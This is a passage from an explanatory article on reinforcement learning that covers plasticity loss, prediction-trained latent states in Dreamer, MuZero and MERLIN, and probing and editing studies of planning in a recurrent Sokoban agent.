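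Reward can also favour a feature that merely correlates with success. In the two-weight illustration, suppose a coloured light at the junction indicates the correct arm in 90% of training episodes. The agent can use the light through a single weight $v$, without memory. When $v$ is 0, its gradient is 0.8, while the memory weights at 0.01 have gradients of 0.01, so the agent learns to follow the light first. By the time $v$ reaches 5, the agent earns 3.58 out of a possible 4, and the gradients on the memory weights have fallen to 2.7% of their original size because the policy gradient vanishes when the agent is nearly certain to choose a particular action. The same process can leave an agent with an unintended goal, which a later section examines.

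### Networks that stop learning

A reinforcement learning agent changes its own training data as it learns, whereas the data in supervised learning usually stay the same. A better policy leads to new situations and different returns, so the network has to keep refitting, and over time it can lose the ability to do so. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old skills.

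One symptom is a shrinking latent state. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained agents with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of experience several times. They recorded the activity of each agent's last hidden layer over many situations and measured its feature rank, the number of directions needed to reproduce 99% of the variation. The policy network's rank eventually declined in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot set-ups, and it declined faster when each batch was reused more often.

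In three of the six games, performance collapsed too. Nearly all units in the layer had stopped responding, so the policy head received almost the same input in every situation and gave the same near-random action probabilities. To prevent drastic changes, PPO stops pushing an action's probability once it has moved by a set proportion. This safeguard fails when different situations share almost the same latent state, because an update for one also changes the action probabilities in all the others. The damage was permanent because a ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for any negative input and then passes no gradient back, so a unit that outputs zero in every situation can't recover through training.

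Individual units can also become nearly inactive during training. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a dormant unit as one whose average activation, relative to the rest of its layer, is below a small threshold. The share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN agents trained on Atari games. *PRIME* (2026) reports that 40–45% of units were dormant with a PPO method that trains several agents together, even though their task never changed. Periodic resets kept the share at 10–18%.

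These indicators do not reliably measure how well an agent is learning. In the *PRIME* experiments, the agents with the most dormant units had the highest feature rank, about 9 to 10 compared with 7. A variant with resets had as few dormant units as the full method, yet its return dropped abruptly during training. Other mechanisms may matter as much, and *SingularClip* (2026) lists two of them. Gradients from earlier tasks can conflict with the current task, and growing weights reduce the effect of an update of a given size. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that most remedies repair the network but leave the cause of declining plasticity unexplained.

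A more direct test is to give the network something new to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to a network's current outputs, train it briefly on these new targets and measure how much of the error it removes:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{\text{error before} - \text{error after}}{\text{error before}}.$$

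Bordne and Biedenkapp applied the test to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on three simulated bodies with noise in the observations or actions. Plasticity fell most early in training. Noise sped up this loss on harder tasks but could slow it on easier ones. Resetting all network weights every 200,000 steps improved the final return on the two harder tasks. The relative advantage of resetting grew with observation noise but not with action noise, and on one task all methods reached similar final returns at an observation noise of 0.05. These results are consistent with a low-plasticity network staying fitted to its early, noisy samples, but they did not test that mechanism directly.

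In the hardest noisy settings, the main failure was instead that the predicted values diverged. Because a TD target contains the network's own prediction, an overestimate can raise the target, which then raises the next prediction. Early in training the agent has tried few actions, so it has little data to correct such errors.

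## Latent states trained by prediction

Reward gives a network only one number per step, while a 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. A network trained to predict those numbers can learn from every step, including the thousands of steps before the agent first finds a reward. Designers therefore often add a prediction loss to the losses based on reward.

Prediction can also shorten the path the gradient has to travel. If a T-maze agent is trained to reproduce each observation from its latent state, the reconstruction error at the first cell provides a gradient for encoding the sign there, in every episode, whichever way the agent later turns. With reward alone, that gradient has to propagate back through 50 steps from the junction.

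### Three things to predict

Prediction losses differ in their target, roughly along the scale of compression described earlier:

- **The observation.** A decoder, which does the reverse of the encoder's job, turns the latent state back into an image. The loss measures how far this image is from the real one. Researchers call this reconstruction.
- **The next latent state.** A small network predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$, and the loss measures the distance to the latent state that the agent actually computes one step later. This is self-prediction.
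- **Rewards, values and policies.** The network predicts only the numbers that the agent needs for choosing actions.

Suppose an agent is in a room with a large television playing a film and a tiny key that it will need several minutes later to open a door. Training the latent state to reconstruct the image strongly favors encoding the film and only weakly favors encoding the key. If the key covers 4 of the image's 4,096 pixels, and leaving it out makes each of them wrong by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their total squared error is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. If the other 4,092 pixels are each wrong by only 0.05, their total squared error is about 10. Reducing that error by 10% therefore lowers the loss about as much as drawing the key perfectly.

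A latent state trained by self-prediction may drop information about the film, as with the screen on the corridor wall earlier, but it may also keep it because the frames are partly predictable. It has to keep information about the key if later rewards or values depend on the key, as it did with the T-maze sign. But no reward in the agent's data depends on the key until the agent has opened the door at least once.

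Predicting rewards, values and policies does not require the network to encode the film. The latent state must include the key only when a current prediction depends on it. That may be too late for a recurrent memory to store the key, as with the T-maze sign.

### Dreamer: predicting the observation

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) stresses that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Dreamer, the best-known agent that uses a world model, nevertheless learns by reconstructing whole observations. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third generation.

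Dreamer's latent state $z_t = (m_t, \xi_t)$ has a deterministic part and a random part. The deterministic part is the recurrent state of a GRU, which serves as the memory:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, \xi_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The random part $\xi_t$ is a vector of discrete codes, and the network computes two probability distributions for it:

$$p(\xi_t \mid m_t) \quad \text{(the prior)}, \qquad q(\xi_t \mid m_t, o_t) \quad \text{(the posterior)}$$

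The prior is a prediction made before the agent receives the observation, and the posterior takes the observation into account. At the start of a T-maze episode, a good prior gives each sign a probability of 0.5. After the agent observes "Up", the posterior gives nearly all the probability to the codes for "Up". A predictor without the random part would have to output a compromise between the two signs.

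The loss at each step, with $\kappa_t$ for whether the episode continues, is

$$-\log p(o_t \mid z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid z_t) - \log p(\kappa_t \mid z_t) + \max\left(1, D[\bar q \,\|\, p]\right) + 0.1 \max\left(1, D[q \,\|\, \bar p]\right).$$

The first three terms train the latent state to reproduce the observation, the reward and the continuation signal. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, which measures how far the prior was from the posterior. A bar marks a stop-gradient, a quantity that training treats as a constant. The fourth term therefore trains only the prior to match the posterior. The last term trains the posterior to be easier to predict, but with a tenth of the weight, because a large weight could remove information from the codes.

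The maximum with 1 is a further safeguard, because these two terms have no gradient once the divergence is below 1. The T-maze sign produces a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a network could encode it without penalty.

Dreamer learns its policy from imagined experience. It starts from the latent states of replayed steps and runs the world model forward for 16 steps, drawing $\xi$ from the prior because imagined steps have no observations. The policy head chooses the imagined actions, the model predicts their rewards, and a value network estimates the return beyond the last step. In the real environment, the agent draws actions from its policy. Whenever Dreamer trains on old sequences, it also writes the newly computed latent states back into the replay buffer, which limits the staleness described in the previous section.

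With one set of settings, Dreamer matched or exceeded specialised algorithms on more than 150 tasks. In the game Minecraft, it learned to collect diamonds without human examples, which requires a chain of 12 items. All ten training runs succeeded within 100 million steps, about 100 days of play, though the researchers simplified the game by speeding up block breaking and providing ready-made crafting actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, in September 2025 and reported that it was the first agent to obtain the diamonds purely from recorded data.

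The 2025 study tested which loss shaped Dreamer's latent state by blocking either the gradients from reconstruction or those from reward and value prediction on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. Dreamer also beat algorithms tuned for ProcGen, a benchmark of 16 games with visual distractions, so irrelevant detail did not ruin its performance.

Tiny objects cause more trouble. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the parts that matter in five standard control tasks, for instance a ball to a twelfth of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. Their agent, which has no decoder, clearly outperformed Dreamer on these tasks and roughly matched it on 20 ordinary ones. It also trained 1.59 times as fast as their own version of Dreamer because it doesn't generate images.

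### Self-prediction and collapse

An agent without a decoder can be trained to predict its next latent state instead. This prediction becomes perfect if the latent state never changes, but such a state is useless to the agent. Researchers call it representation collapse when training drives the encoder towards this solution.

A one-number example shows how it happens and how a stop-gradient can prevent it. Let the encoder multiply an input $x$ by a weight $\phi$, so that $z = \phi x$ and $z' = \phi x'$ at the next step. The predictor multiplies $z$ by a weight $\theta$. The average loss is

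$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\theta\phi x - \phi x')^2\right] = \tfrac12\, \phi^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\theta x - x')^2\right].$$

Its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $\phi$ times the average squared error of predicting $x'$ from $x$. Unless that prediction is perfect, every update shrinks $\phi$ towards zero. If $x$ and $x'$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the best $\theta$ is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.36. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\phi$ falls below 3% of its initial value within 100 updates.

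Now put a stop-gradient on the target, so that training treats $\phi x'$ as a constant. The gradient becomes

$$\phi\,\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\theta x - x')\,x\right].$$

For the best $\theta$, the prediction error is uncorrelated with $x$, so this gradient is zero and $\phi$ doesn't shrink. Ni and colleagues generalize this to linear encoders with many outputs, proving that the matrix $\phi^\top\phi$ keeps its initial value if the predictor is always optimal. Outputs that start out different therefore stay different, although the encoder can still change which parts of the history they represent.

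Real encoders aren't linear, and the agent also trains them on reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same result for them. On four simulated walking bodies, with latent states of 50 numbers, removing the stop-gradient reduced the rank from 50 to a low value and lowered the returns. The rank fell much less when the stop-gradient was kept. In grid worlds, the rank declined even with a plain stop-gradient, but it stayed high when a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed the target.

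Ni and colleagues also compared prediction targets while keeping the rest of the reinforcement learning algorithm the same. In one experiment, they added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of the walking bodies as distractors. As the number of distractors grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their next latent state. The distractors were independent from step to step, so the damage must have come from training on unpredictable targets rather than from having more to remember.

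Agents trained on reward alone did worse than both, although no loss required them to predict the distractors. Evidently, the absence of that requirement isn't enough to make a network ignore irrelevant input.

Another experiment used 20 grid worlds where the agent sees only a small area and gets a reward only on success. Self-prediction clearly beat training on reward alone, and predicting observations did better still. The observations made good targets because they were clean and predictable. A constant latent state also can't reproduce them. Ni and colleagues recommend self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for sparse rewards, but they did not test either on camera images.

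For images, Morihira and colleagues replace the stop-gradient's indirect protection with a loss that directly penalises collapse. They map the latent state to a vector of the same length as the encoder's image features, and compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between entry $i$ of that vector and feature $j$ over a batch of steps. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2.$$

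A constant vector correlates with nothing, so the first sum stays high. If several entries duplicate one feature, the second sum rises. Many earlier agents without decoders avoided collapse by training on randomly shifted copies of each image, but adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer worsened its performance on the tasks with tiny objects. Morihira and colleagues haven't yet tested R2-Dreamer with moving backgrounds.

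*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) predicted continuous latent features instead of reconstructing pixels, and matched Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game where earlier agents without reconstruction had fallen behind. Dreamer therefore seems to depend on reconstruction because it needs some detailed target, which doesn't have to be pixels.

### MuZero: predicting rewards, values and policies

MuZero, which DeepMind developed for board games and Atari, has no loss for observations or for the next latent state. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three functions. An encoder turns the current input into a latent state $z_t^0$, a dynamics function steps it forward for imagined actions, and a prediction function outputs a policy and a value:

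$$(z_t^{k+1}, \hat r_t^k) = g(z_t^k, a_{t+k}), \qquad (\hat\pi_t^k, \hat v_t^k) = f(z_t^k).$$

MuZero trains on recorded sequences. It runs its model forward with the recorded actions, typically for five steps in Atari, and compares the predicted reward, value and policy with targets. The reward target is the real reward. The value target combines several real rewards with a later value estimate. The policy target comes from a search, explained in the next section, that MuZero runs with its model before each move. The latent states may take any form that makes these predictions accurate. MuZero encodes its input afresh at every real step, so it keeps no information from before the few frames in that input.

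The theory behind this design is value equivalence, introduced by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions $v$ if they give the same result for

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

in every state and for every combination of policy and value function in the sets. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 0 and 10, with equal probability. A model that always predicts a third state worth 5 is wrong about what happens but gives the right average. If the agent's policy changes and the third state is now worth only 2, the model's answer is wrong too.

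A larger set of policies and value functions therefore leaves fewer equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues prove that eventually only the true model remains. For an environment with 102 states and four actions, like the T-maze, four suitably different policies and 102 suitably different value functions are enough to determine all the transition probabilities. MuZero trains on far fewer policies and value functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data.

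He and colleagues measured how close trained models come to this ideal, using two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Predicted returns were almost exact over very short horizons. The errors grew with each further step, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also predicted returns inaccurately for the better policies that the same agent learned later.

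This limits what an agent can discover by planning. When He and colleagues let the search explore all actions evenly, without guidance from the learned policy, it failed completely in Breakout and in one of the control tasks, although the same search worked with a perfect model. The learned policy normally steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, so MuZero can play very well even if its model is unreliable for unfamiliar ones.

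Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder that turns MuZero's latent states into pictures. The pictures were accurate for the board games Go and Gomoku, at least over short horizons. In Atari games, they became unreliable after more than about five imagined steps, the length used in training. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before the first imagined step.

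The latent state may still encode the ball when the decoded picture omits it. This agent scored about 359 points in Breakout, close to the 383 of an agent without a decoder, which would be hard without tracking the ball. The decoder may have left the ball out because drawing a few pixels reduced its loss too little, as with the network and the tiny key. Guei and colleagues also trained the agent's encoder on the decoder's loss and, in Atari, on a self-prediction loss, so ordinary MuZero may encode even less of the picture.

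### MERLIN: prediction decides what to store

An agent can encode a fact when it is visible and still forget it minutes later. Dreamer's recurrent memory has to learn to carry the fact forward, and it gets a gradient for this only if a later loss in the same training sequence depends on the fact. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem with MERLIN, which combines prediction with an external memory.

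One of MERLIN's two parts, the memory-based predictor, compresses each observation from about 10,000 numbers to a latent state of about 100. Like Dreamer, it computes a prior from its memory and a posterior that also uses the new observation. Its decoders reconstruct the image, the agent's own motion, the last action and reward, and any text instruction. At every step, the predictor writes the latent state to a new row of memory. Next to each latent state, it stores a weighted sum of the ones that followed, so the entry for a landmark also contains information about the goal that the agent found behind it.

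The second part, the policy, can read this memory but not write to it. Wayne and colleagues blocked the policy's gradient from reaching the predictor, so the policy-gradient loss had no influence on what MERLIN stored. Reward still influenced what it stored, because the predictor also had to predict the return. Too little weight on that prediction made the latent states insensitive to reward, and too much made them insensitive to the other inputs.

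For comparison, they trained an LSTM agent and an agent with a similar external memory, called RL-MEM, without reconstruction losses. RL-MEM also writes one vector to memory at every step, so the important difference is how the agents learn what to put in it. Three of the tests were:

- **A card game.** The agent turns over cards one at a time and scores by finding pairs. MERLIN learned an optimal strategy, while the other two failed to solve the game.
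- **Navigation.** In large mazes, MERLIN returned to a goal more than twice as often per episode as the others.
- **A T-maze with a delayed question.** The agent first passes two objects that have no value, one in each arm. It then collects apples elsewhere. Finally it sees one of the objects in a glass box and has a single chance to choose the arm where it saw that object. MERLIN learned the task, and the others performed at chance.

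MERLIN backpropagated gradients through only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while the longest task lasted six minutes. It could learn with such a short window because the loss that trains it to store an observation is computed when the observation occurs. A window ten times as long helped RL-MEM on a few tasks, but RL-MEM still did worse than MERLIN, even with much more training. In the card game the window already covered the whole episode, so truncated gradients can't explain RL-MEM's failure there.

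The results support training by prediction more strongly than strictly separating the predictor from the policy. MERLIN performed worse without the reconstruction losses or the return prediction, but it didn't need the gradient block that separated the predictor from the policy. It stored every moment instead of selecting which ones to store, and overwrote the least-read memory rows when space ran out.

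Later agents kept different parts of the design. Dreamer also combines a prior, a posterior and reconstruction, but its memory is a recurrent state. The agent of Hung and colleagues in the previous section kept the external memory and the reconstruction loss. GTrXL outscored MERLIN without reconstruction, so reward can train a good memory if the architecture is suitable and the agent gets enough experience. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reported better results on long memory and navigation tasks from a Dreamer-style agent that uses a Transformer to predict the encoder's features for the next observation. Based on ablations, the paper attributes the gains to the Transformer and to predicting one step ahead.

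## How latent state and memory produce an action

To choose an action, the simplest policy head uses the latent state $z_t$ to compute a score $w_a \cdot z_t$ for every action. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula given earlier for attention.

Suppose at the T-junction, after an "Up" sign, up scores 2, down scores −2, and left and right score 0. The probabilities are then about 78% for up, 1% for down and 10.5% each for left and right, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The memory of the sign affects the turn only through the four scores. After a "Down" sign, the scores for up and down would swap.

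Random draws let the agent try different actions during training. Afterwards they mostly do harm, especially where mistakes are permanent. An agent that picks the right action 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of getting through 30 steps without a mistake. Many trained agents therefore take the action with the highest score. Bush, Chung and colleagues switched to this rule after training the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

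The value head estimates the return from the same latent state. This estimate helps with training, as explained in the section on reward, but after training an agent of this kind would choose the same actions without the value head.

### Searching with a learned model

An agent with a learned model can instead use its latent state to predict what its actions would lead to. *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a nearly minimal version. For each available action, the model predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, apart from occasional random moves. Looking one step ahead is not enough in the T-maze corridor, because moving left and moving right both give a reward of 0.

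MuZero looks further ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each node is a latent state and each branch an imagined action:

1. The encoder computes the latent state for the current input. This is the root of the tree.
2. Starting at the root, the search follows promising branches until it comes to an action that it hasn't tried yet.
3. The dynamics function computes the latent state and the reward that follow from this action. The policy head gives a probability to each action available from there, and the value head estimates the return beyond that point.
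4. The search adds up the predicted rewards and the value, with discounting, and updates the average value of every action along the path.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. The agent then favours the action at the root with the most visits.

Which branches count as promising depends on both heads. A typical rule follows the action with the highest

$$\text{average value of } a + \pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1 + N_a},$$

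where $N$ is the number of visits to the node so far and $N_a$ the number that went to action $a$. Suppose the policy head gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, but every visit to A returns a value of 0.2 and every visit to B returns 0.8. If untried actions count as 0, the first 17 visits all go to A. The next one goes to B, whose high value then attracts all the rest. After 50 visits, B leads by 33 to 17 and the agent plays it, although the policy head alone would have chosen A nine times out of ten.

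*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same kind of search in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that uses the real rules of chess instead of a learned model like MuZero's. Both systems also use the visit counts as the training target for the policy head. In the example, the policy head would learn to give B a higher probability, so a later search would try B sooner. Both systems still use the value head after training, because the search uses it at every new node.

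### What counts as planning

MuZero plans because its designers gave it a model and a search procedure. A model-free agent has neither of these, only an encoder, perhaps a memory, and the two heads, and it trains on reward alone. To ask whether such an agent can plan, we need a definition of planning that doesn't require an explicit model.

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The definition allows any method of prediction but excludes simple reactions. For example, a T-maze agent that turns the way the sign pointed may not be planning, because it may never have represented any action beyond the next one.

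*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. It defines a search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. An agent could have a plan that drives its behaviour without having searched in this way.

### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

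Both groups studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. A good player has to think ahead before the first push, because the agent can't pull boxes, and a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and loses the level.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the shape of a grid. In the agent of Bush and colleagues, each of three layers stores 32 numbers in its cell for every square of the board. A layer updates every square by applying the same filters to the 3 by 3 patch around it. The network runs all three layers three times before each action, and each run is called a tick. The output of the top layer feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so every action comes after nine layers of computation. The memory then carries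 over to the next step of the game.

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember anything that has gone out of view. Its memory can hold unfinished calculations instead.

Guez and colleagues had already found behaviour that suggested planning. Their agents rivalled systems with explicit search and solved more levels when given extra time before the first move. But a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC for 250 million steps, until it solved 97.3% of new levels, and looked for plans in its memory.

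### Reading the plan

The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". They took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

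Each probe predicted a square's label using only weighted sums of the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, and averaged it over the five possible labels so that the many squares labelled "never" would not dominate. For box pushes, the second-layer probe scored 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe of the square's raw contents. For the agent's own moves, the third-layer probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.23 for the raw contents.

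When the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares, the score for box pushes rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 for probes reading the memory, but from 0.25 to 0.52 for those reading the raw board. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

The plan is a map with arrows rather than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained much larger probes on the whole memory to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes of the raw board. Such a map shows the routes but not which one the agent will follow first.

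When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with an arrow missing. At the start of a level, the paths grew from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at once. In some levels, the arrows first formed a short route that was blocked, and a longer one then replaced it. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues selected them as illustrations.

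### More time, better plans

If the network builds its plan step by step, extra computation should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 additional ticks. Over these ticks, the decoded plan became a better predictor of the agent's later behaviour. They also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more accurate plans solved more additional levels when given the extra time.

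Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six such thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent placed its first box on those levels about four steps too early. It made a push that looked good before its plan was complete, and that push blocked the rest of the solution.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Giving it six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of these early circles. The F1 score of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 during other steps at the same point in an episode. In agents trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced much of the walking. Some circles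 may be mistakes, but together these results are good evidence that training on reward taught the agent to wait until its plan was ready.

An action can benefit an agent by changing the agent's own latent state. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of such behaviour, modelling thinking as a choice that changes the agent's internal state and so leads to a better action in the environment.

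An agent can also keep planning while it does something useful. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that ran through their layers only once per step, and applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two of them. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few game steps, and they scored almost the same. Memory carried over between steps lets a shallow network continue its calculation where it left off, and agents without it needed more layers and still did worse.

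### Changing the plan

Probes show that the plan is in the memory, but the agent might not use it to choose actions. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues edited the memory. A probe has a weight vector for each answer, and adding an answer's vector to a square's 32 numbers makes the memory look as if it contained that answer.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

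| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vector | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: probe vector | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route at the third layer, the standard deviation across five random vectors was 37.9 points, so some of them must have worked much of the time. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the other one. The comparison is most convincing for the box's route at the third layer, because random vectors almost never changed it.

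After a successful edit, the decoded plan usually showed the long route too, including squares that the researchers had not edited. The network had built a new plan around the edited entries.

These levels were simple, and both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tried edits on hard levels, adjusting the strength of each edit. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they counted the best of the directions that did not obviously ruin the level. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. When they stopped editing, the network often formed a better plan and followed it. The box map has a strong influence on hard levels, while most of the agent's own steps seem to follow from where the boxes have to go.

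### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of another DRC of the same size. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers examined all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold future moves. For example, in a channel for "box right", a high number at a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

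Bush and colleagues had probed the LSTM's cell, $c_t$. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied its output, which earlier sections called $z_t$ and which matters much more in their network. Replacing the carried-over cells with their average values reduced the solve rate by 21%, but doing the same to the outputs left the network unable to solve any level.

The network builds a plan in several overlapping stages. First, filters that respond to the image start paths by putting positive numbers into the path channels at positions next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.

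Other filters, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen the paths by copying activity from a square to its neighbour along the channel's direction. In the "box right" channel, a forward filter copies activity to the right, from the box towards the target, and a backward filter copies it to the left, from the target towards the box. If the box and target are 12 squares apart and each path grows by one square per update, the paths meet after six updates instead of the twelve that one path alone would need. Filters that copy activity between channels add turns, but they are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it.

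The same filters remove dead ends. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, and the filters copy these along the path just as they copy positive ones. As an illustration, suppose a square on the path holds 0.6 and the wall square next to it holds −2. A filter that adds half of the neighbour's value leaves

$$0.6 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.4.$$

The square now passes a negative number to its other neighbour, and the path fades backwards from the wall. If the path forked further back, the other branch can replace the faded one.

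The researchers tested this in a large level where the path from the target first ran into a wall. When they made the negative numbers near the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and extended it through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for the long-range channels and 49% for the short-range ones. They suggest the short-range figure is lower because negative numbers in those channels also have other functions.

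Where two good routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other, and a small difference in activation grows until only one direction remains active. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and copy it across the grid, where the policy head reads it. Editing these channels changed the next action as intended in 99.7% of cases. After each move, the new image cancels the part of the path that the agent has completed.

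### Testing the mechanism

If the path channels store the plan, erasing them should lower the solve rate more than erasing other channels. At each step, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues erased what a chosen group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current image. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this difference could come from the larger number of channels, so they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

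Their account also suggested a way to make the network solve larger levels. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the paths faded before they were long enough. Making the filters that maintain the memory 1.2 times as strong let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 without further training.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kind of structure. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels in each that predicted moves or the next action very well, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had filters for extending paths, and most had channels that suppress each other. The mechanism therefore develops regularly when networks of this design are trained on this game.

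In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network planned. The agents had no web access and were not given the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, they arrived at 8.3 of 11 findings from the original paper. They did better on the probes than on the interventions, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. Chung also worked on the original paper, and the language models could have learned about it in training. However, other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so recall alone probably does not explain the result.

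### Does the network really evaluate its plans?

The DRC clearly represents future moves, and changing those representations changes what it does. It is less clear whether it evaluates the moves. It abandons routes that run into walls, so a predicted consequence affects its choice. But Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

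Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues see the path activations as something like action values. Positive activations spread from targets, negative ones spread from obstacles, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. The resemblance is limited because the activations don't reflect a route's length. The network normally prefers shorter routes only because it completes them first. When the researchers started it with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, it completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

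The network therefore favours the route it finishes first, unless an obstacle rules that route out. I would call this planning in Bush and colleagues' broad sense, though the network evaluates routes much more crudely than MuZero, which assigns a value to every imagined position. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why it sometimes changes its plan needlessly when an obstacle's shape changes slightly or the agent's position shifts by one square.

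### Other architectures and games

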